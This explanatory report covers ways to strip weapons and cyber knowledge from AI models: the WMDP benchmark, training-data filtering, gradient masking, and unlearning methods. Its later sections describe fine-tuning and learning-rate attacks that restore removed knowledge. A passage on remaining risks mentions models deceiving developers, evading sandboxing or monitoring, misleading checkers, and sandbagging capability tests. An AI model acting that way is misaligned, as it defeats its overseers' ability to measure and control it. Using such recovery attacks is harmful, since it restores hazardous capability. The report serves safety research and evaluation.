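Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists. This would let defenders keep much of the capability they would otherwise lose, but the original model would still be on the developer's computers, where someone could steal it or the model itself could misuse its capabilities. Anthropic gets a similar result without unlearning by offering separate Fable and Mythos versions. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version, according to Anthropic's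 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### The WMDP benchmark

Once the applicant and assessor have agreed on what to remove, they need a way to measure whether it is gone. Asking a model for real weapons information is risky, and publishing the questions would be riskier. Researchers therefore use proxy benchmarks, which test models on related but less dangerous material. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 developing a prominent one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

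WMDP consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668. Release notes copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, explain some of the cuts. The team dropped overly long cyber questions and, with help from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, biology questions with too little potential for misuse.

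Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions after first setting out the stages of an attack. In biology, these run from the initial idea through design, building and testing to release. In a cyberattack, the attacker gathers information about the target, finds a flaw and writes an exploit, uses the exploit, and keeps control of the machine. About two-thirds of the original cyber questions concerned finding flaws and preparing to exploit them, which is often the hardest stage.

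The writers could not ask about the most dangerous information directly, so they looked for material close to it:

- **Precursors:** research that comes before a dangerous technique, so that a model without the research should know less about the technique
- **Neighbours:** questions near the boundary of a sensitive topic, but on the safe side of it
- **Components:** single parts of a larger whole, such as one element of a cyberweapon, chosen because they are mainly useful for attack

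At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Two more looked for sensitive information in the biology and chemistry questions, and lawyers helped check the set against export rules.

The public questions therefore leave out a good deal. The writers mostly excluded defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because they didn't want developers to remove it from models. They limited what they asked about releasing a pathogen and left some areas of dual-use biology off the public list. They also withheld 122 biology questions that turned out to contain sensitive information. Li and colleagues used these as a private check, and two models scored about the same on them as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track knowledge of more dangerous facts, but weaker evidence about practical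 help, because the private questions came from the same writers in the same format.

Li and colleagues think a model that scores low on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They also warn that relying on this benchmark alone may create a false sense of safety, and there are several reasons to take the warning seriously.

The benchmark's questions test facts, but a cyberattack depends heavily on skill. A model might not recognise the name of an attack tool and still be able to write an exploit from source code it is given. In biology, multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would help someone through weeks of failed experiments. The benchmark also doesn't change as new threats appear, and it tests the model without the documents or software that an attacker might give it.

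A low score may also mean that the model has the knowledge but doesn't produce it. Shankar and colleagues conclude that WMDP and similar benchmarks are good at detecting suppressed behaviour but cannot certify that knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues trained a simple detector to read the correct answers from their unlearned models' internal activity, and it did only slightly better than chance. This is evidence against the knowledge remaining in an easily readable form, but it doesn't rule out recovery through further training.

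Even without cheating, a developer can also easily tailor removal to a public test. Li and colleagues withheld the WMDP questions from their unlearning method, but for biology they gave it the papers they had used to write those questions. Part of the fall in the score may therefore reflect the loss of those particular papers. An applicant whose restart depended on the score would have an incentive to tailor the removal even more closely, so the assessor needs private questions drawn from other sources.

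High scores on WMDP also need careful interpretation. Zephyr-7B, a small model, scored 66% on the biology questions in 2024, and Li and colleagues caution that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine its facts into a plan. They suggest that experts test a model more fully when it scores high. This is a sensible use of WMDP, but a much more modest one than deciding whether a halt should end.

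### Risks that remain after removal

Removing weapons knowledge addresses misuse by people but does very little about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for misalignment, covering models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic's main near-term concern is that models working inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety.

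A model would not need to know any virology to do any of this. It would need access, trust and ordinary engineering ability, which also make it valuable to the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore gives misalignment a separate threat model, and bases its argument about that risk on the models' limited ability to act covertly, assessments of their behaviour and safeguards on internal use.

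Removing selected knowledge may not remove the bad behaviour itself. Barez and colleagues doubt that it can reliably change a model's values, because values emerge from everything the model has learned. They see some promise in removing a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as how it is trained and tested, since a model could use this knowledge to deceive its developers. That might help in some products, but it would be hard to do in a model that helps with AI research, which has to understand how models are trained and tested.

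Removing cyber skills would help more than removing knowledge of biology. OpenAI notes that a model able to get around sandboxing (the isolation of a program from other systems) or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track and limit every other risk. A model that is bad at exploiting software would be easier to contain, whatever it was trying to do. But it could still do harm through systems its developers have let it use, by writing subtly faulty code or misleading the people who check its work.

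A model could also fail a test of hazardous capability on purpose, which developers call sandbagging. It would then get the same low score as a model that no longer had the capability. OpenAI's framework calls for testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, for a cautious estimate of what the model could do if it tried.

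## Leaving hazardous material out of training

A model that never learned a hazardous fact can't recall it for an attacker or hide it from a tester. In tests on biology, data filtering has come close to producing such a model, but it has done much less to reduce the cyber skill of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Filtering also requires training a model again, which is awkward for a developer under a halt.

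### How the filter works

The training data for a large model runs to hundreds of millions of documents or more, far too many for experts to read. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a cheap keyword search to clear most documents and a more careful check for the rest. Their procedure in *Deep Ignorance* has four steps:

1. **Build a blocklist.** The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents, a collection that Li and colleagues had put together for their unlearning experiments.
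2. **Search every document for those terms.** A document goes straight into the training data unless it contains at least two of them. About 92% of documents passed at this point.
3. **Send the others to a classifier.** This is a small model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates how likely a document is to be hazardous and rejects anything above a set threshold. A leaflet telling people to cover their coughs may mention pathogens, for example, but the classifier should let it through.
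4. **Train a new model from scratch** on whatever is left.

Nearly all the computing goes into the fourth step rather than the first three. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The first 500 billion were general web text. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage of training, included more high-quality and specialised material.

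The study compared an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. The strong filter deleted every document that the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the last. The weak filter worked the same way in the first stage, but in the last stage it used the classifier, which kept almost half of the flagged documents.

For most of the training data, both filters relied on keywords alone, and they threw away a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the filtering had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. It finds nearly all the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless.

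This over-filtering seems to have done little harm. The filtered models were trained more than once on a small part of the remaining data, to match the unfiltered model's token count, and they did about as well on tests of general knowledge, language and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues claim this only for abilities outside biology, so a developer would still need to check ordinary biology, where over-filtering is most likely to do damage.

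### Resistance to relearning

O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, the proxy benchmark, to test whether the hazardous knowledge was missing. They asked the questions both as ordinary multiple choice and in a format where the model doesn't see the list of options and the researchers check which answer it rates as the most likely continuation. The filtered models scored no better than chance in the second format. Filtering lowered scores less on ordinary multiple choice, perhaps because a model can learn tricks for picking the right option without knowing the subject.

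The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on Li and colleagues' biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models remained resistant throughout, although attacks that interfered directly with a model's internal activity were surprisingly effective in the multiple-choice format.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested how filtering and circuit breaking hold up under harmless fine-tuning. Circuit breaking is a kind of further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it starts to deal with a forbidden topic. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which contain no weapons research, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Many customers fine-tune models for innocent reasons and could disable a fragile safeguard without meaning to.

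Circuit breaking probably leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a small change can unblock it, but an attacker has to teach the subject to a model trained on filtered data.

The experiment favoured the filter in one respect. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from the same collection of papers that Li and colleagues had drawn on for the test questions, so the filter might miss hazardous biology that uses other vocabulary. But the attack also used this collection, which makes the filtered model's resistance more impressive.

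Even so, 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning for a determined attacker, and the filtered models could still use hazardous documents supplied in context. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave more protection than either method alone, so developers who filter still have reason to use other safeguards.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data with the same number of examples.

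The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions by about three percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction Anthropic reports. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code.

This result is much weaker than O'Brien and colleagues', probably for two reasons. The unfiltered model barely beat guessing, which left little capability for a filter to remove. Chen and colleagues also chose a threshold that spared ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects that suffered most when they filtered harder, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much.

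The study is more useful as a guide to choosing a filter. Chen and colleagues first compared several classifiers on test documents written by Claude. The classifiers had to recognise answers to hazardous questions without flagging ordinary science. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, did best, but running it over the whole training set would have cost too much. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples did almost as well.

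The small classifier worked better on its own than in combination with Sonnet. In the combined approach, the small classifier searched everything and Sonnet helped with the final decision. When the researchers trained a model on data filtered this way, its score on the hazardous questions went up slightly. They suspect that real training documents were too different from the ones Claude had written.

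An assessor therefore can't judge a filter by its accuracy on a set of sample documents. Chen and colleagues also checked some of the documents their filter had flagged and found that it had flagged them correctly. That is a sensible check for false alarms, but it can't reveal hazardous documents the filter missed. The best evidence comes from comparing a model trained with the filter to one trained without it, and a developer can start with small models to keep the cost down.

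Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore what their filter removed. They suggested also filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. This might make a model less able to carry out such strategies.

It is less clear that filtering would make a model better behaved. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text filtered out, and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities such as rudeness, which doesn't require rare facts, or willingness to help with a crime.

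### Confining the knowledge to weights that the developer can delete

Every filter makes mistakes, and they are hard to avoid when a useful document contains one hazardous paragraph, because the developer has to either keep that paragraph or discard the whole document.

*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers at Anthropic and Stanford, describes removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. Token filtering gave a better trade-off than document filtering. For models with 1.8 billion weights, learning medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing, while the models kept their ability in related fields.

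Another answer, called gradient routing, is to train on the hazardous material but control where in the network the model stores it. A gradient is the set of small corrections to the weights that training calculates from each example. Normally these corrections can change any weight in the network. With gradient routing, the developer directs the corrections from hazardous examples into a reserved group of weights and later deletes that group.

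Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version, selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of every layer of the network and then treats the training examples according to their labels:

- **Hazardous:** the model reads the example normally, but training changes only the reserved weights.
- **Clearly harmless:** training switches the reserved weights off while the model reads, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
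- **Unlabelled or uncertain:** training proceeds as usual and can change any weight.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The earlier form of gradient routing blocked corrections at a different point in the calculation, which disrupted other learning and still let some hazardous knowledge into the weights the developer keeps.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates mislabelled data. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the hazardous subject, hazardous examples that were not labelled as such also tend to change those weights most, even though their updates aren't restricted to them.

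Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the part of the network meant to hold the Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the network. If an ordinary filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

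Leakage stayed at or below 2% even when the researchers left 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as they enlarged the model from 8 million to 64 million weights. That trend would be very helpful if it continued. Filtering, by contrast, may become less effective as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately corrupted training data, which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. A filter that misses the same fraction of a larger training set lets more bad documents through, so larger models would need more accurate filters.

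They also tried the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. One comparison filter removed only articles classed as biology, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology, until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never had biology removed.

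| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlearning, with the method from Li and colleagues' WMDP work** | 50 | 13 million |
| **Filtering out biology** | 325 | 85 million |
| **Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects** | 350 | 92 million |
| **Selective gradient masking** | 350 | 92 million |

Masking was only as durable as the strict filter, but it left the model knowing more about medicine, chemistry and the environment. Training needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. The model also seemed to have truly lost biology knowledge, because it got worse at predicting biology text in general instead of failing badly on a few technical words.

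These models are much too small for Shilov and colleagues to get meaningful results from WMDP. They measured how well a model predicts text, which is very different from whether it could help with a weapon. Biology also made up nearly 4% of their Wikipedia data, probably a far larger share than real weapons material has in a normal training set. The step counts in the table aren't comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000, because the models, the data and the definition of recovery all differ. The comparison within the table is more informative, and it favours acting during pretraining over unlearning by about seven to one.

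### Filtering cyber material from frontier models

Developers of much larger models already filter hazardous biology out of their training data. OpenAI reported doing so for the open-weight model it released in 2025, with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune (2025). But outsiders have had few chances to see how much difference filtering makes. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

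In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion weights that it planned to publish. The company had removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, but kept general programming material. It also tested a similar version without these measures, which allowed an unusually clear comparison, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

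The test was Moonshot's own and involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| **Kimi K3, the predecessor** | 33.3% |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro, with cyber material removed** | 81.0% |
| **DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model** | 85.7% |
| **Similar version of K3.1 Pro, with nothing removed** | 90.5% |

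With filtering, K3.1 Pro failed 19% of the tasks, twice as many as the unfiltered version, but it still solved well over twice as many as K3. The new training raised the score by almost 48 points, and without filtering the score would have risen by less than 10 points more.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek's model scored higher, so Moonshot could reasonably say it had succeeded. That argument might not have satisfied a resumption condition with a fixed baseline.

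Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training added after pretraining. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining was therefore still in the weights when the filtered training began. O'Brien and colleagues got their results by leaving the material out from the start, so K3.1 Pro isn't a test of their method at full scale.

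It is still good evidence about how cyber skill grows. K3 already had all that earlier knowledge but solved only a third of the tasks. Most of K3.1 Pro's ability came from later training, from which Moonshot had tried to remove the cyber material. Some of that material may have slipped through, but the simpler explanation is that a model that gets much better at reading, writing and debugging code also gets better at attacking it. K3.1 Pro did become a strong programmer, scoring 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

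Outside testers have found a similar rise. American and British government evaluators had tested the original K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. K3 was also much worse than those models at writing exploits.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Mythos 5, although neither completed the hardest network. In June the US government had allowed only approved organisations to use Mythos 5. By November anybody could download K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on these tests even though its developer had filtered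 it.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, and it concludes that this gap has broadly held. Filtering may have kept K3.1 Pro from narrowing the gap, but it didn't noticeably widen it. The effect of filtering is hard to judge more precisely without an outside test of the unfiltered version.

Anthropic has tried something similar with models whose weights it keeps private. It attempted to reduce cyber skill in Claude Opus 4.7 and avoided cyber tasks when training Opus 5. Opus 5 still came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but was well behind at exploiting them.

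This difference makes sense because finding a flaw is much like the debugging that any good programming model practises, while turning the flaw into a working attack takes steps that ordinary programming rarely requires. A model that hasn't practised those steps is likely to be worse at them. However, other differences between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may account for part of the gap. The gap also doesn't show how quickly someone with the weights could close it by training the model on those steps.

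Leaving out cyber tasks still looks worthwhile, since exploitation is the part that does the damage. But it will probably work less well than filtering out rare biological facts, because a model learns the underlying skill from all the code and programming tasks in its training.

A cyber limit based on filtering would also need rechecking with each new model. The same filter could leave much more cyber capability in a model that is better at programming, as the rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro suggests.

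### Why filtering suits the next model

If the developer of a halted model chooses to filter the training data, it has to repeat weeks or months of pretraining, and then the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and safety tests. In 2026, Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Neither Fable 5's developer nor OpenAI could have counted on producing a filtered replacement in that time.

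The replacement would also be a new model, which might have different weaknesses or new abilities that nobody had tested for, so the assessor couldn't assume that the old model's results still applied. If the filter proved too weak, as Anthropic's two-step filter did, the developer would learn this only after paying for another training run. Trying the filter on small models first should catch the worst mistakes, but it may not have the same effect on a model hundreds of times larger.

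Moonshot's approach is quicker because it starts from the existing model and filters only the later training data, but the model keeps whatever it learned earlier. Going back to a copy saved before the model saw any hazardous material is unlikely to help much, since such material is usually mixed in from the beginning. In O'Brien and colleagues' data, the blocklist flagged more than 8% of the general web documents in the first stage.

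Filtering costs much less if a halt comes before a big pretraining run than if it comes just before release. Before the run starts, filtering adds little more than the cost of designing and running the classifier, because the developer was going to pay for the run anyway. Just before release, the developer may have to write off most of what it spent on training. An assessor who wants filtering would do better to ask for it as a condition of starting the next run than as a condition of releasing the finished model.

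Gradient masking could avoid this problem for developers who plan ahead. Because the hazardous knowledge is stored in reserved weights, one training run produces models with and without it. If a halt came later, the developer could delete the reserved weights and offer the reduced model for testing almost at once. Shilov and colleagues suggest keeping the full version for trusted users in areas such as medical research and biosecurity. Someone could still steal that version, as with Li and colleagues' similar proposal for unlearning.

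To do this, a developer would have to choose the hazardous subjects before training, use more computing power, and rely on a method that researchers have so far tested only on models thousands of times smaller than K3.1 Pro. The method would also not protect against dangers that nobody had thought of when training began.

However the developer filters the next model's training data, the halted model's weights still exist and are no safer than before. The developer can delete them, store them securely, restrict who uses them, or try to remove the hazardous capability from the existing weights.

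## Unlearning in a model that has already been trained

A developer under a halt has a finished model that it can't release, and unlearning is the quickest way to change what the model knows. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, unlearned hazardous biology from a model with 7 billion weights in 250 training steps of four examples each. The RMU method saves further work by changing the weights of only one layer, according to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025). Pretraining the model again without the biology would mean going back through the whole training set.

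The result is also recognisably the same model, so the assessor can compare it directly with the version that caused the halt. But the knowledge usually seems to stay in the weights, where a small amount of fine-tuning can bring it back.

### How three methods work

Each method needs a forget set, which is text containing the material the developer wants to remove from the model, and a retain set, which is ordinary text the model should still handle well. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. The methods differ mainly in their choice of loss.

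**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** came from Li and colleagues, who published it together with the WMDP benchmark. It works on activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads a token and that later layers use to work out what comes next. RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction, so that the later layers receive something close to noise. It also holds the activations for ordinary text where they were. In the notation of Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, with the retain term written out, the loss is:

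$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\Big[\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\Big[\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - h_o(t) \rVert^2\Big]$$

- $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set.
- $x$ is a piece of text, $t$ is a token in it, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the set.
- $h(t)$ is the activation for that token in the model during unlearning, and $h_o(t)$ is the activation in the original model.
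- $u$ is the random direction, and $c$ sets how far along it to push.
- $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between two activations.
- $\alpha$ sets how much weight to give to preserving ordinary text.

How much general knowledge a model loses through RMU depends a lot on the settings. Xiao and colleagues ran RMU until a model's score on hazardous biology was close to chance, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 65% to 46%. An RMU model that Li and colleagues released lost only about one point on the same general test.

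**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** works on the model's outputs. A language model assigns a probability to any passage of text, and NPO lowers the probability of hazardous passages relative to a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the original:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

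$\theta$ is the set of weights being trained, $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability the current model assigns to passage $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability under the reference model. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the pressure on a passage fades.

That fading is NPO's main improvement over gradient ascent, an older method that runs training in reverse on the forget set. Gradient ascent keeps pushing a passage's probability down however low it gets, which can damage the whole model. NPO starts with the same push but weakens it as the passage becomes less likely. If $\beta$ is 1, a passage that has become a tenth as likely as it was gets about 18% of the original push. Developers usually add an ordinary prediction loss on the retain set to protect the model's other abilities.

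**Circuit breaking** changes activations, as RMU does, but has no random target. It trains the model so that its activations for hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones, which leaves later layers without the signal they used to rely on. Xiao and colleagues give the loss for a close relative called MLP Breaking, which acts on the parts of each layer where models seem to store many of their facts:

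$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\sum_{t \in x} \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle h(t), h_o(t) \rangle}{\lVert h_o(t) \rVert^2}\right)\right]$$

The angle brackets mean that the two lists are multiplied number by number and the results added up, which gives zero when the activations are at right angles. The loss is then zero too, and it no longer drives changes to the model. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the retain term penalises changes to activations on ordinary text, as in RMU.

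None of these losses directly measures whether the model still has the knowledge. Shankar and colleagues distinguish between suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, which would make the model equivalent to one trained without the material. They argue that hazardous knowledge needs true forgetting, but found no method that reliably achieves it.

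### Ten examples

Li and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on the whole forget set could undo RMU. That result alone was not very alarming, because a model can learn almost anything from the right documents. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried fine-tuning on text with none of the removed material.

They used Zephyr-7B, the small model in which Li and colleagues had tested RMU, and compared RMU and NPO with ordinary refusal training on the same topics. Ten examples from the retain set were enough to restore most of the hazardous knowledge:

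| Score on hazardous biology questions | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| **After the safeguard** | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| **After fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples** | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Ten harmless examples can't teach a model this much about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. The models' general knowledge hardly changed. With 1,000 unrelated examples, all three models recovered completely.

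Developers turned to unlearning because refusal training is easy to undo, yet the RMU model recovered more of its knowledge from ten examples than the model trained only to refuse. NPO resisted recovery somewhat better than either, but the difference would not matter to an attacker with 1,000 pieces of ordinary text.

### Holding some of the facts back

Many relearning experiments leave it unclear whether fine-tuning on material such as hazardous papers uncovered knowledge the model still had or taught it the subject again. The number of training steps doesn't settle this, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how many steps a model would need if it had truly lost the knowledge. A developer can also deliberately make fine-tuning slow, which would make it look as if the knowledge had been deleted.

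Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, dealt with this by keeping some of the removed facts away from the attacker:

1. They collected facts that are independent of one another, such as the years in which various 20th-century events took place.
2. They unlearned all of them.
3. They fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. They tested it on the remaining fifth, which the fine-tuning had never shown it.

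Telling a model when one event happened doesn't help it work out when an unrelated event happened. If unlearning had deleted the held-out dates, the model would still have to guess them after fine-tuning on the others. But if unlearning had only stopped the model from answering this kind of question, fine-tuning on some of the dates could restore its answers about all of them. Good answers about the held-out dates must therefore come from information that was still in the weights.

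Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of deletion. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has deleted the answer if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, someone who could inspect the unlearned weights in every possible way would be no better placed to choose between 1948 and 1949 than someone who had never seen them.

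The researchers mainly used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent, keeping only settings that lowered the model's score on material it was meant to retain by at most 5%. In each run, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on 628 facts and held back 157. They then divided its score on the held-out facts by the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. This accounts for any benefit from practising the question format. For facts learned in pretraining, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after every unlearning method.

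Unlearning looked more effective on facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning (made-up birthdays). Experiments that teach a model fictional facts and then remove them may therefore make a method look better than it is. Hazardous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining, so an assessor should test knowledge acquired there.

A high score on the held-out facts is strong evidence that they survived, but a low score is weaker evidence that they were deleted, because a different attack might still recover them. The same caution applies to the detector Li and colleagues trained to read answers from their unlearned models' activations. Deeb and Roger point out that such detectors do badly on RMU models even though people have recovered the knowledge in other ways, including with hand-written prompts.

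The held-out test also works only for facts. Deeb and Roger had to discard WMDP questions that tested skills or shared information with other questions. Exploit writing can't easily be divided into independent pieces, because practising on one program makes a model better at attacking another. An assessor could use this test to check a claim to have removed virology, but it would be much less useful for checking a claim to have removed hacking.

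### Why so little training is enough

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for the quick recovery. Each activation they studied is a list of 4,096 numbers, but most of the variation between them lies along a few directions that many texts share. Unlearning mostly changes these shared directions, and an attacker's fine-tuning easily restores them, often by more than 90%.

They also derive an approximate formula for the share of unlearning's effect that an attacker reverses along a given direction $k$:

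$$R_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

In this formula, $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the activations vary along the direction, $T_r$ is the number of fine-tuning steps, and $c$ is a constant (unrelated to the one in RMU). If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, an attacker who has reversed 90% of the change along the first will have reversed only about 2% along the second. The derivation simplifies how networks learn, but the measurements follow a similar pattern.

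Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* that unlearning trains weights that previously did little to suppress the hazardous answer, and leaves the weights that produce the answer largely unchanged. On their account, further training disrupts this suppression and the answer comes back.

Both accounts could be right, and both suggest changing what unlearning alters in the model. Xiao and colleagues remove the shared directions from the activations before they calculate the loss, so that training has to act on the less common ones. Li, Li and colleagues discourage changes to weights that didn't help produce the hazardous answer.

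### What happens when attackers tune their learning rate

Some researchers have designed safeguards to withstand fine-tuning. One of the best known, TAR, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model to resist them. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested ten earlier defences and found that none withstood relearning once they varied the attacker's learning rate.

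The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights, and anyone who fine-tunes a model has to choose one. The table gives results for three of the defences and for a model with no defence, all versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The highest learning rate was 30 times the lowest.

| Model | Score before the attack | Result at the lowest rate | Steps to pass 60% at the highest rate |
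|---|---|---|---|
| **RMU** | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | 23 |
| **NPO** | 28% | 51% after 510 steps | 46 |
| **TAR** | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 66 |
| **No defence** | 48% | Passed 60% after 93 steps | 10 |

TAR failed after about 126 steps at a rate five times higher than the lowest. An assessor who tried only the lowest rate would have thought it almost perfect. A method labelled RR, which is probably circuit breaking, failed after about 23 steps at the highest rate.

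O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model lasted the longest of the earlier defences, but it also passed 60%, after about 126 steps at the highest rate. This is much worse than the result they reported, and it suggests that the durability of filtering also depends on how the attacker trains.

The attack also raised the undefended model's score, from 48% to more than 60%, so it must have taught the models something about the subject or the test. These figures therefore don't show that all the knowledge was still in the weights. But the attack produced a useful model with very little work, which is what matters to an attacker.

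### Limits on slowing an attacker down

Defences like TAR try to make fine-tuning harder. Rosati and colleagues asked how far this approach could go in principle. For an efficient training method and a well-behaved loss, the number of steps $k$ that is enough to get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible loss is roughly

$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta^* \rVert^2}{\epsilon}}$$

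where $\theta_0$ is the set of weights the attacker starts with, $\theta^*$ is the set the attacker wants, and $L$ measures how sharply the loss can curve.

A defender could try to increase the distance between the released weights and the weights an attacker wants to reach, but a pretrained model is already close to weights that work well for most tasks. The defender could also release the model at a point where training gets stuck, but such points are rare and very hard to find. The remaining option is to make the loss curve sharply, which forces an attacker to take tiny steps because larger ones overshoot and ruin the model.

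Rosati and colleagues' own defence, SpecDef, increases the curvature by making a few layers stretch their inputs by a huge amount and adding layers that cancel the effect. The model's answers stay practically the same, and the change takes less than 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion weights. With a strong enough setting, the model broke down at every learning rate they tried in the relearning test, before it could recover the hazardous knowledge.

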